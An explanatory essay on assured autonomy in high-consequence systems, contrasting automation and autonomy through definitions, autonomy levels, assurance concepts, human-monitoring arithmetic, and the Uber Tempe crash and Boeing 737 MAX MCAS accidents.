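# Assured autonomy: what it requires of high-consequence systems and how autonomy differs from automation

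## Automation, autonomy and assurance

Assured autonomy is the practice of giving a machine authority to make consequential decisions (autonomy) only where evidence justifies confidence in how it will behave (assurance). It matters most for high-consequence systems, whose failure can kill, injure or cause other severe and irreversible harm, such as driverless vehicles, unmanned aircraft and the controllers of power networks. The field draws on software verification, safety engineering, reliability, risk management, ethics and law.

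### One journey, two vehicles

Two hypothetical driverless services carry passengers from a railway station to a hospital four kilometres away. All figures about them are illustrative.

On a rail line with a fenced guideway, platform doors keep people off the track, no other traffic crosses it, and a signalling system sends each train its permitted speed and stopping point. The engineers could list nearly every situation in which a train has to act, such as when the section ahead is clear or occupied, the doors are open or shut, or the speed is over or under the limit. They wrote the response to each situation before any train ran.

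The other is a shuttle on public streets. It serves the same two stops, but a delivery van may block the lane, a child may step off the kerb, or a police officer may wave traffic through a red light. Nobody can list every such event beforehand. The designers give the shuttle a goal (reach the hospital stop) and some limits (stay on mapped streets, never exceed 30 km/h). Its software chooses how to reach the goal within those limits, including whether to wait behind the van or pull round it, and how much room to leave a cyclist.

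Neither the train nor the shuttle has a driver, but only the shuttle is autonomous. The train is automated because it carries out a procedure fixed in advance, under conditions its designers specified. The shuttle chooses its own actions towards a goal, within authority that people delegated to it and in conditions that nobody fully specified.

### Where to draw the line

Specialists would mostly agree on how to classify the train and the shuttle, but for different reasons, which lead to different answers in harder cases. *Assured Autonomy Survey* (Rouff and Watkins, 2022) found no clear agreement among researchers and practitioners on when a system counts as autonomous. It cites a distinction drawn by the computer scientist Truszkowski and colleagues, for whom automation replaces a routine manual process with a sequence of steps, some of which a person may still perform. To them, an autonomous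 system has self-governance and self-direction, and emulates the human process instead of simply replacing it. The shuttle's software also consists of steps, so the distinction works only at the level of the task, where the train follows a script for the journey and the shuttle does not.

Missy Cummings, an engineering researcher, emphasizes data in distinguishing automation from autonomy. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Cummings (2019) writes that automated systems apply clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous sensor readings, while autonomous ones take in an unstructured world, generate alternatives and decide under uncertainty. The example fits this distinction well. A track sensor reports "occupied" or "clear", but software has to infer from the shuttle's camera images whether the van is parked or about to pull out, and the inference can be wrong even when every part is working.

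The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, written for a programme on assuring robots and autonomous systems, defines autonomy as the capability to make decisions free from human control. It adds that an autonomous system has both the capability and the authority to decide. All software "decides" in the sense that it takes one branch or another, so York counts only decisions that a person might otherwise have taken and that need some understanding of the situation, such as telling a pedestrian from a lamp-post. A kettle that switches itself off is automatic rather than autonomous. York expects the word "autonomy" to be used where the environment is open, the range of options is very large and the uncertainty is considerable, but acknowledges that the boundary is not sharp.

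The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) makes the grant of authority central to autonomy. Its *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025) describes an autonomous system as one that achieves goals "within delegated and bounded authority" while operating with little or no outside control. A June 2016 study by the Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, used similar wording. As quoted in C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), the board described autonomy as the delegation of a decision to an authorised entity within specific boundaries, and added that systems governed by prescriptive rules that permit no deviation are only automated. AIAA's wording lacks that exclusion, so it might also cover the guideway train, which reaches its goal within limits that somebody set. Delegation is still the most useful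 idea for assurance, because the person or organisation that delegates authority can be asked what justified it.

Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, calls a system automated if people know for sure how it will behave in a specific situation, and autonomous if they are unsure. By this definition, a system could oddly lose its autonomy because engineers came to understand it better. But the definition does help explain why autonomy is difficult to assure. Engineers argue that an automated system is dependable by tracing its behaviour in detail, including its defects, and they need some other argument for a system they cannot trace that way.

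Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, an article in the vertical-flight magazine *Vertiflite*, rejects nearly all of this and argues that automation and autonomy differ only in supervision. The developer builds automation, and the user grants autonomy by trusting the machine enough to stop overseeing it. Supervising means watching while able and willing to intervene, so a machine is autonomous if the person watching it has no means of acting and can only observe. Task complexity does not matter, so a lift can be autonomous. Newman likes the objectivity of this test, and has a point that autonomy belongs to a device in use and not to the device alone. But the test puts a lift and a street shuttle in the same class, although the evidence needed to trust them differs enormously.

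The ISO/IEC 22989 definition, as quoted in bidt's *Autonomous systems*, is much stricter. It reserves "autonomous" for systems that can modify their own intended domain of use or goal without outside intervention. The shuttle cannot switch itself to carrying freight, so it is not autonomous by this definition.

Adding a third case, the shuttle with an attendant aboard who will press a stop button, shows how far the definitions diverge.

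| Definition | Train, unsupervised | Shuttle, unsupervised | Shuttle with attendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction (Truszkowski, in Rouff and Watkins) | Automated | Autonomous | Autonomous unless the attendant steps in |
| Decisions under uncertainty (Cummings) | Automated | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Decision-making capability and authority (University of York) | Automatic | Autonomous | Autonomous, with shared decisions |
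| Delegated, bounded authority (AIAA) | Arguable | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Predictability (Fraunhofer IESE) | Automated | Autonomous | Unclear: unpredictable but monitored |
| Supervision (Newman) | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Power to change its own goal (ISO/IEC 22989, in bidt) | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

Most of the disagreement comes from conflating two variables: how much of the situation the designers foresaw, and whether someone is ready to catch a mistake. An assessor needs to know both, but Newman's test covers only the second and Cummings's only the first.

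### Autonomy without AI, and AI without autonomy

Autonomy is also easy to confuse with artificial intelligence. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) distinguishes autonomy from both AI and automation, though autonomy may use AI methods and often has automation as a building block. A shuttle could in principle steer round the van using a hand-written search over laser distance measurements, with no trained model. A program that marks suspicious patches on an X-ray for a radiologist, by contrast, is AI but has no autonomy. AIAA calls such programs decision aids because they inform or recommend but do not act.

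Autonomy and machine learning often occur together in practice. *Assured Autonomy*, a programme page from the US defence research agency DARPA, explains that higher autonomy in unstructured surroundings increasingly depends on machine learning. The shuttle's pedestrian detector, for example, is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. An assessor has to find out both which parts of a system are learned and which decisions the system may take alone, because a hand-written planner with wide authority can be more dangerous than a learned component with none.

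### Levels, and what they leave out

Many engineers prefer to grade autonomy instead of drawing one line between it and automation. The oldest influential scale, by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), has ten levels. In Rouff and Watkins's account, the operator does everything at level 1. The machine offers options at level 2, recommends one at level 3, and at level 4 selects one that the operator may or may not carry out. At level 5 it acts if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives notice in time for the operator to stop it. From level 7 it does the whole job, and the levels differ in how much it tells the operator afterwards. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job. Rouff and Watkins suggest that one could call a system autonomous from level 7.

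This scale describes the relation between operator and machine, but not the task or the surroundings. A kettle does its whole job and clicks when it has finished, so it is at about level 7. The train and the shuttle could also be at that level.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the six familiar levels of driving automation. At Level 0 a person drives. At Level 1 the system steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within stated conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures by reaching a stable state, such as a stop at the kerb, so no one has to be ready to take over. Level 5 removes the stated conditions, so the system can drive wherever and whenever a typical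 driver reasonably could.

SAE International treats these levels as nominal categories, though people often read them as a ranking of sophistication or safety. Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. Manufacturers assign a level according to design intent, because no set of tests could conclusively establish one, and the level implies no judgement of performance. SAE's own example is close to the guideway train. People movers and airport shuttles on enclosed courses have been Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather is technically much more demanding. The street shuttle would also be Level 4, and nearly all the difference in difficulty between it and the guideway train lies in the operational design domain, the stated conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic in which each system is meant to run.

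SAE also avoids the word "autonomous". It argues that a vehicle that relies on outside communication is better described as cooperative, and that even the most advanced driving system does not govern itself in the legal sense because it obeys its users' commands.

Some researchers would drop levels of autonomy. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, cites an argument by Bradshaw and colleagues that discrete levels are meaningless at best and dangerous at worst. Pittman keeps levels but objects that designers assign them on paper, while a system in use may show more or less autonomy than its stated level. Pittman proposes comparing a system's observed actions with a table of human ones, but this method is so far only a theoretical sketch. Standards bodies still use levels. ISO (2025) issued a new set for earth-moving machinery, and the international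 counterpart of the driving levels, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is listed as "to be revised".

### The vocabulary of assurance

York defines assurance as "justified confidence in a property". Confidence without justification is just trust, which a good demonstration video can produce. The confidence also applies to a particular property, so "the shuttle is assured" is incomplete unless it specifies the property. In practice, "assurance" also refers to the work of producing that confidence. The property varies by field. Rouff and Watkins note that software engineers usually mean that a program matches its requirements, while security specialists mean that its information stays confidential, intact and available.

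Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Validation is checking that the specification, and the system built to it, suit the intended use. Suppose the shuttle's specification requires it to give way to pedestrians at marked crossings. Engineers test it at every marked crossing on the route and it gives way each time, so verification succeeds. Outside the hospital, though, visitors cross between parked cars because the marked crossing is 200 metres away. Validation should catch this gap in the specification. The University of York uses "validation" for checking the specification alone, and NASA uses it for checking that the finished system fulfils its purpose, but an assessor needs both verification and validation.

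Certification is a formal decision by a recognised body, such as an aviation regulator, that a system meets specified requirements. It depends on assurance and cannot replace it, because a certificate is only as reliable as the requirements and evidence behind it.

York defines safety as the degree of freedom from hazard risk. A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, and risk is severity multiplied by probability. Very different harms can therefore have the same risk figure. Suppose a jolt that bruises a passenger happens once in 1,000 trips and has a severity of 0.01 on some scale, while a fatal collision happens once in 1,000,000 trips and has a severity of 10. Both come to 0.00001 per trip. Few people would regard the two as equal, which is one reason high-consequence systems need more than a single risk figure.

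Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function for a stated time under stated conditions. A highly reliable system can still be unsafe, though people often treat reliability and safety as the same thing. For example, if map-makers place a shuttle stop where a cycle lane runs between the kerb and the vehicle, the shuttle could pull in and open its doors as designed on every one of 10,000 trips, each time into the path of bicycles. York would class this flaw as systematic, meaning that it lies in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance. Random failures, such as a worn relay, follow statistical patterns that reliability engineers can model, but those models would not reveal the badly placed stop.

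Whether stopping is safe depends on the surroundings. Suppose a train halts whenever a door sensor loses its signal, and on damp days eight journeys in a hundred end with passengers stuck between stations until a technician resets the system. The train is unreliable, but nobody is in danger, because nothing else can enter that stretch of guideway. If the shuttle behaved the same way, it might stop across a junction.

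### How the field got its name

The Defense Science Board's 2016 study stressed that armed forces would not adopt autonomous systems they could not trust. On 16 August 2017, DARPA (2017) announced a research programme called Assured Autonomy, managed by Sandeep Neema. According to Neema, existing safety standards were developed for systems with a human in the loop and assumed that a system stops learning once it is in service. DARPA also doubted that developers could compensate for these shortcomings by driving test vehicles until the accident statistics looked good enough.

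*Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for prospective researchers, illustrated the point with a car's brakes. Engineers can assure the safety of a system in which the driver presses the pedal and electronics carry the command to the wheels. They cannot do so when a camera, a trained neural network and an adaptive controller command the same brakes to avoid collisions. Neema defined assurance as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence". This is looser than York's definition, since a declaration can give unjustified confidence, but the programme itself was about evidence.

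The programme's goal was what DARPA calls continual assurance, in which assurance is given provisionally at design time, then monitored and re-evaluated in operation as the system and its environment change. Teams would develop methods for designing and verifying systems with learned components, monitors to enforce safety limits during operation, and safety arguments that software could update as evidence came in, and would test them all on experimental vehicles. Neema planned three phases between 2018 and 2022, with targets that the briefing labelled as illustrations. One was to cut the number of physical trials needed for assurance from between 10,000 and 100,000 to between 10 and 100. Another was to cut the computing overhead of monitoring from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. DARPA (2020) reported that the first phase had ended by January 2020 with demonstrations on air, land and underwater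 platforms.

The Computing Community Consortium, a US body that convenes computing researchers, widened the subject beyond defence. It held workshops in October 2019 and February 2020, then a third event to discuss the draft findings. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), which reports the results, concluded that assurance holds only in its intended context and is never final, a view close to DARPA's continual assurance. It also described a circular problem in which nobody can deploy autonomous systems at scale without proper assurance, but assurance cannot be complete until they are deployed at scale. Its complaint that the United States had no national research programme on the question seems overstated, since DARPA's was two years old, though that programme dealt mainly with military vehicles and hardly at all with law, ethics or the public.

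Johns Hopkins University took the broad view too. Its Institute for Assured Autonomy, run jointly by the university's Applied Physics Laboratory and its engineering school, began with $30 million of internal money. *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* (LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues, 2021) describes three pillars: the technology, the ecosystem of people and machines around it, and policy and governance. It also states that no one could yet vouch that autonomous systems are always safe, secure, ethical and reliable. Between 2017 and 2021, the term's meaning broadened from a set of engineering tools for learned components to something nearer to a whole discipline, and people still use it in both senses.

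### What each discipline contributes

The wide sense is justified in practice because each contributing discipline catches problems that the others miss. Verification and validation supply the basic evidence about behaviour. Without them, a team can describe the shuttle's hazards in detail but not know whether the software avoids them. Both depend on usable requirements, and Topcu and colleagues call the lack of clear requirements for new kinds of autonomous system a significant bottleneck.

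Safety engineers start from the harm and work backwards, which is how they find dangers in parts that work as designed. LaPointe and colleagues imagine a railway station whose doors lock automatically to confine a gunman and trap the victims with him, although the locks themselves would pass a test. Reliability engineers assess whether the brakes, sensors and computers will keep working after long use, including in wet weather. Without their figures, a safety argument describes a shuttle only in factory condition, which doesn't last long in service.

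No vehicle is free of risk, so somebody has to decide which hazards to remove, reduce or accept. Without this risk management, a project tends to spend its effort on whatever is easiest to test and has no principled way to decide when to stop. Topcu and colleagues warn that weak requirements expose the public to danger now, while excessive ones can stifle a technology that might have protected people later.

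Risk totals do not show who bears the risk. If the shuttle's detector recognises standing adults more reliably than people in wheelchairs, the average risk may look very low even though wheelchair users bear most of it. This would not violate any specification unless someone had written one to cover it. Whether the distribution is fair is an ethical question, and Topcu and colleagues argue that designers have to ask it at the outset, since values enter a design whether or not anyone chooses them.

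Accountability determines who must answer when the shuttle hits someone: the manufacturer, the operating company, the remote supervisor or the authority that licensed the route. Topcu and colleagues want the law to address, among other questions, who is responsible when a person and a machine were both involved and it is unclear which was at fault. Accountability also has a technical side, because investigators need records to trace a failure to its cause. If nobody has a duty to keep those records, the same failure can happen again.

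Both the consortium and Johns Hopkins add security, with good reason. Small alterations to a stop sign can make image-recognition software misread it, and evidence of how the shuttle behaves without interference is of little use in predicting how it would respond to such tampering.

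## Why handing over decisions calls for more confidence

Arguments for assuring autonomous systems tend to conflate the claim that we need more confidence in these systems with the claim that this confidence is harder to get. Rouff and Watkins, for example, reason that operating without a human makes a system much more complex, that complexity makes errors more likely, and that the errors are riskier because there may be nobody to stop them. All of that is plausible, but a system can require a lot of confidence without that confidence being hard to get.

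The confidence a system needs depends on what a failure can do and who could catch it in time. The difficulty of gaining that confidence depends on how open the system's surroundings are, how much of its behaviour comes from training, and how complex it is. A film recommender is hard to assure because it is opaque and its users' tastes keep changing, but it needs little proof before use. The interlock that stops a lift from moving with its doors open needs a great deal of proof, which engineers can supply because the device is simple.

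### The arithmetic of the human safeguard

Suppose a system fails dangerously f times per hour, and a person catches a fraction c of those failures before they hurt anyone. Then:

harm rate = f × (1 − c)

If the tolerable rate is, for example, one harmful event in 10 million hours, the machine's allowable failure rate is that rate divided by (1 − c).

| Fraction of failures a person catches (c) | Machine may fail dangerously once in |
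|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100,000 hours |
| 0.9 | 1 million hours |
| 0.5 | 5 million hours |
| 0 | 10 million hours |

Removing a very good attendant from the shuttle therefore makes the requirement on its software a hundred times stricter, even though the code is the same, which is why handing over decisions calls for more confidence. The same calculation applies to safeguards that are not people. A signalling system on the guideway that can brake the train independently of the train's own controller also has a value of c.

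The formula is crude because it counts every uncaught failure as harm and leaves out the harm a person can add, for example by pressing the stop button in the middle of a junction. It also treats c as fixed, when c depends heavily on how much time the attendant has to react. At 30 km/h the shuttle covers about 8 metres a second, so if the attendant needs a second and a half to see a problem and react, the shuttle travels more than 12 metres before the brakes begin to work. The same attendant might catch nearly every case of the shuttle creeping towards a closed road but very few cases of it pulling out in front of a motorcycle.

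If the designers assume that c, the probability that the attendants catch a failure, is 0.99 and it is really 0.9, harm will be ten times as frequent as they planned. To be 95 per cent confident that c is at least 0.99, a team would need to stage about 300 failures and see the attendants catch every one. Even then, the trial might overstate c, because the attendants would probably know that it was under way.

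### How well people watch machines

In the classic short paper *Ironies of Automation*, which covers process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable still leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including watching for rare faults. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can monitor for faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

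Taking over is also difficult because manual skill fades without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a novice, just when the process is going wrong and needs unusual skill. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but an attendant alerted by a sound from the dashboard has no such chance to prepare.

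When a machine is used because it decides better or faster than a person, a human monitor cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge advised providing a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and not building the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

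Later experiments measured some of this. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simple simulator while automation monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. Participants caught about a third of the missed faults when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they missed very few. So c can be high when monitoring is the whole job and the session is short, but those conditions are more typical of a trial than of a year of service.

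Takeover times also vary widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Urgency would shorten the long times, but a design based on the average driver will give slower drivers too little time. Topcu and colleagues note that the handover itself can introduce failures, since the machine's control state has to match the operator's understanding of who is in charge.

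This evidence complicates the arithmetic because c and f are linked. Bainbridge warned that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. If engineers improve the shuttle so that it fails once in a million hours instead of once in 100,000, but the attendant, having seen nothing go wrong for months, catches 90 per cent of failures instead of 99 per cent, the harm rate does not change.

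*The ironies of human factors* (2025), which starts from Bainbridge's paper, argues that the discipline treats human variability as a liability to eliminate or control, even though few of its own solutions would work without it. That seems right, and the formula leaves it out. An attendant who waves a confused cyclist past, or smells an overheating battery, has prevented harm that no one had listed as a failure to catch. Removing the attendant also removes this help, which is much harder to estimate than c.

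### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records.

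| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the software classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | The laser scanner registers an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classes her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
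| 1.5 | Unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

No sensor failed. Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not work out that something was moving steadily across the road. It also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were at a marked crossing. It could still predict a path across the road from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

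Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the hardest braking it allowed could no longer prevent the collision once the delay ended, the software would not brake hard merely to soften the impact. Uber had also set Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

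That left the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, so the design needed a c close to 1. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, which the NTSB judged was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator was looking down towards a phone streaming a television show and looked up about a second before impact.

In the 31.5 minutes that the car had been moving on public roads, the operator spent 34 per cent of the time looking down. If failures strike at random moments, and an operator catches every failure that begins with eyes on the road and none of the others, then c, the share of failures caught, is roughly 0.66. A system whose designers had counted on 0.99 would cause harm 34 times as often as planned. For an illustrative fleet of 100 shuttles running 12 hours a day, that is one harmful event about every eight months instead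 of one every 23 years. This estimate comes from one person on one trip, a brief glance down may leave time to recover, and an operator looking at a hazard may still fail to react to it. Even so, 0.99 looks optimistic.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The case is better evidence of how an organisation comes to believe in a value of c that it has not measured than of Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because the show was playing for the whole drive and attention had no chance to fade. Uber had an inward-facing camera in the car, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, infrequent checks had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one,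 which let it run more cars.

Two people who each catch 90 per cent of failures would together catch 99 per cent if their lapses were independent, but they are never fully independent because the same uneventful drive makes both people less attentive. In Uber's case, the second person had also spent much of the time annotating events on a laptop. The NTSB still counted removing the second person as the loss of a layer of protection. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put the second person back, added a camera system that sends an alert within seconds when the driver looks away, left Volvo's braking switched on, and dropped the one-second delay.

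### Why the evidence is harder to get

The Tempe crash also shows most of what makes confidence hard to obtain, starting with the specification. Uber's instructors trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road away from crossings, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. People in the company therefore knew about the situation, but the software's design left it out. More often, the knowledge isn't in a form that engineers could write down. An experienced driver can tell that a child on the pavement is about to run, but could not give a programmer a rule for predicting it.

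Open surroundings make this worse because the possible situations are endless. Topcu and colleagues add that such surroundings change over time, sometimes abruptly, and may include people who want the system to fail. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but that experience did not prepare the software for a woman with a bicycle.

Learned behaviour is harder for engineers to check. When the train's controller brakes too late, an engineer can find the rule responsible and read it. A trained detector's behaviour is stored in a very large set of numbers, and an engineer can't tell from reading them why it mistook a pedestrian for a lamp-post. Memory also makes testing harder. According to Rouff and Watkins, autonomous systems keep large amounts of information about their surroundings, and their later actions depend on earlier results. A tester who shows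 the shuttle the same street corner twice may therefore see two different actions, both consistent with its design.

Giving a system more authority increases the number of situations its assessors must consider. If an autonomous shuttle may only slow down and stop behind an obstacle, they need evidence about its braking. If it may also pull round the obstacle, they need evidence about oncoming traffic, cyclists alongside, the view past the obstacle and every combination of these. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a scene give more than a billion combinations. More authority also raises the confidence required, because a vehicle that can cross into the oncoming lane can do more damage.

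A whole fleet can also share a fault. Human drivers make different mistakes on different days, but every Uber test car of that model was running the same software, so any of them could have made the same error in the same situation. Such a fault can hurt many people before anyone traces it, and a hundred vehicles that share it don't provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence of safety. However, one repair fixes them all. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

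Comparing these difficulties with ordinary practice for safety-critical software shows where they matter. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (2013), by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly of the University of York, condenses that practice into four principles and a further one about confidence, together known as "4+1". The table paraphrases the principles and applies them to the two vehicles.

| Principle | Train | Shuttle |
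|---|---|---|
| 1. Define safety requirements that address the software's part in each hazard | Engineers work from a nearly complete list of situations | Nobody can list every hazard on a public street |
| 2. Keep the intent of those requirements when breaking them into detail | "Never enter an occupied section" becomes speed and braking rules that a reviewer can compare with it | "Notice pedestrians" becomes a collection of labelled images, which may leave out wheelchairs or people pushing bicycles |
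| 3. Satisfy the requirements | Reviewers trace each rule to code and to tests | Tests sample the detector's behaviour, and there is no rule to trace |
| 4. Find and control hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces | Analysts look for familiar faults, such as timing errors | The detector may fail on images that look ordinary to a person |
| +1. Match the confidence in all this to the software's contribution to risk | Feasible, at a cost | The riskiest functions, such as detecting people, are the ones with the weakest evidence |

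Failing to meet principle 1 does the most damage, because any gap in the requirements carries through to the other principles. A team can perfectly decompose, satisfy and test a set of requirements that is incomplete. In Tempe, the software did roughly what its design called for. It discarded an object's history each time it reclassified the object, which belongs under principle 4 because the danger arose from the design itself.

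The principles still hold for the shuttle. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, in *The Safety of Autonomy*, argue that autonomy does not undermine existing safety processes, but that engineers must supplement them, especially where learned components handle perception and decisions. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, are a little more cautious. They see gaps that engineers must close before such systems reach the integrity of conventional ones. They recommend causal models of the system and its environment, which would help engineers assess more rigorously whether the requirements are complete. For the shuttle, such a model might link low sun to glare, glare to a missed pedestrian, and the miss to late braking, so that a team could check whether any requirement covers each link. Burton and colleagues also expect some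 uncertainty to remain regardless, because it comes from the complexity of the system and its surroundings.

### Scoring the train and the shuttle

A single level of autonomy hides nearly all of these differences. In *INSYTE*, Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025) instead propose eight scales, each running from 0 to 5, which allow about 1.68 million profiles. Here is one reasonable scoring of the two hypothetical vehicles, both without an attendant.

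| Dimension | Train | Shuttle | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | 0 | 2 | Engineers wrote all the train's rules; much of the shuttle's behaviour comes from data |
| Adaptiveness | 1 | 3 | The train has a few fixed reactions; the shuttle also works out new ones as it drives |
| Breadth of functionality | 2 | 3 | Both do a few kinds of task, but the shuttle does many variants of each |
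| Depth of functionality | 1 | 4 | The train's steps are few and routine; most of the shuttle's involve replanning |
| Environmental diversity | 2 | 5 | The street has no fixed list of things or interactions |
| Environmental dynamism | 1 | 5 | Street scenes change often and fast |
| Independence from intervention | 4 | 4 | Both need a person only occasionally |
| Independence from oversight | 4 | 4 | Staff audit both regularly, after the event |

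Some of these are judgement calls. One could give the shuttle a 4 for dynamism because little on a 30 km/h street moves very fast, but Porter and colleagues suggest taking the higher of two neighbouring levels when in doubt, to avoid underestimating risk.

The vehicles score the same on the last two rows, which are the ones most scales of autonomy measure. The first six rows, where the vehicles differ, are a fair guide to how hard each will be to assure. Putting an attendant in the shuttle would lower its oversight score from 4 to 0 without changing the first six. The software would be just as hard to understand, and the case for running it would depend on the attendant.

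The framework has no scale for consequences. A shuttle that carried only parcels through the same streets at walking pace would have almost the same profile but could do far less harm. An assessor therefore cannot tell from an INSYTE profile how much confidence to ask for. Nor has anyone shown that the profile predicts accidents. Porter and colleagues tested the framework with sixteen professionals, and fifteen thought it could be useful in their work, which is encouraging about its usability but doesn't settle much else.

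One of the sixteen also saw the profiles as a way to spot bad combinations, such as a rigidly specified system in a very dynamic world. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily make a system safe.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

If the confidence required in a system depends on the consequences of an error and on who can catch it, very simple automation can require as much confidence as any autonomous system. A flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX is a clear example.

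The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it handle more like them. MCAS measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS was automation by any sensible definition, since it didn't learn, plan or choose among goals.

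Boeing first limited each MCAS movement of the tail to 0.6 degrees. After flight tests showed that MCAS was also needed at low speeds, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, which the tail reached in just under ten seconds. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but if the sensor still indicated a high angle, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

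In its safety assessment, Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a category in which US guidance tolerates roughly one occurrence in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure may occur only about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing chose the milder rating because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement within a few seconds as a runaway tail and follow the existing procedure, which ends with using two switches to cut power to the tail's motor. In other words, Boeing assumed a c close to 1, but it did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

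On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and other warnings indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than twenty times, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker. The aircraft hit the sea within about twelve minutes of take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. The same aircraft had developed the same fault the day before, but that crew, who had a third pilot on the flight deck, used the cut-off switches and flew on to their destination.

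Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration then reminded pilots of the procedure. Even so, on 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 just after take-off, and MCAS began to push the nose down. The crew did cut the power to the tail's motor. But the engines were still near take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to move the tail with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

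In September 2019, US accident investigators reviewing Boeing's assessment found that its simulator tests had covered the unwanted tail movement but not the many other warnings that a bad sensor would set off. A House of Representatives committee reported a year later that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing therefore had evidence years before the first crash that pilots might respond too slowly to be a reliable safeguard.

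The Boeing crews were working desperately hard, so a camera that checked where they were looking would not have helped. Their c was low because they had too little time and too many alarms, and the Lion Air crew did not know the function existed. This is also a problem for Newman's test, which depends only on whether someone is supervising. The pilots had a switch and were willing to use it, but they could hardly supervise a function that nobody had told them about.

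The MCAS case shows that autonomy does not in itself raise the level of confidence a system needs. MCAS would have ranked low on almost any scale of autonomy, but it needed about the highest confidence required in civil aviation. This was because it could push the nose down repeatedly, close to the ground, based on a single sensor, and pilots could not be relied on to stop it. Autonomous systems often have wide authority and no supervisor present, which is probably why people think autonomy itself is the reason they need more confidence.

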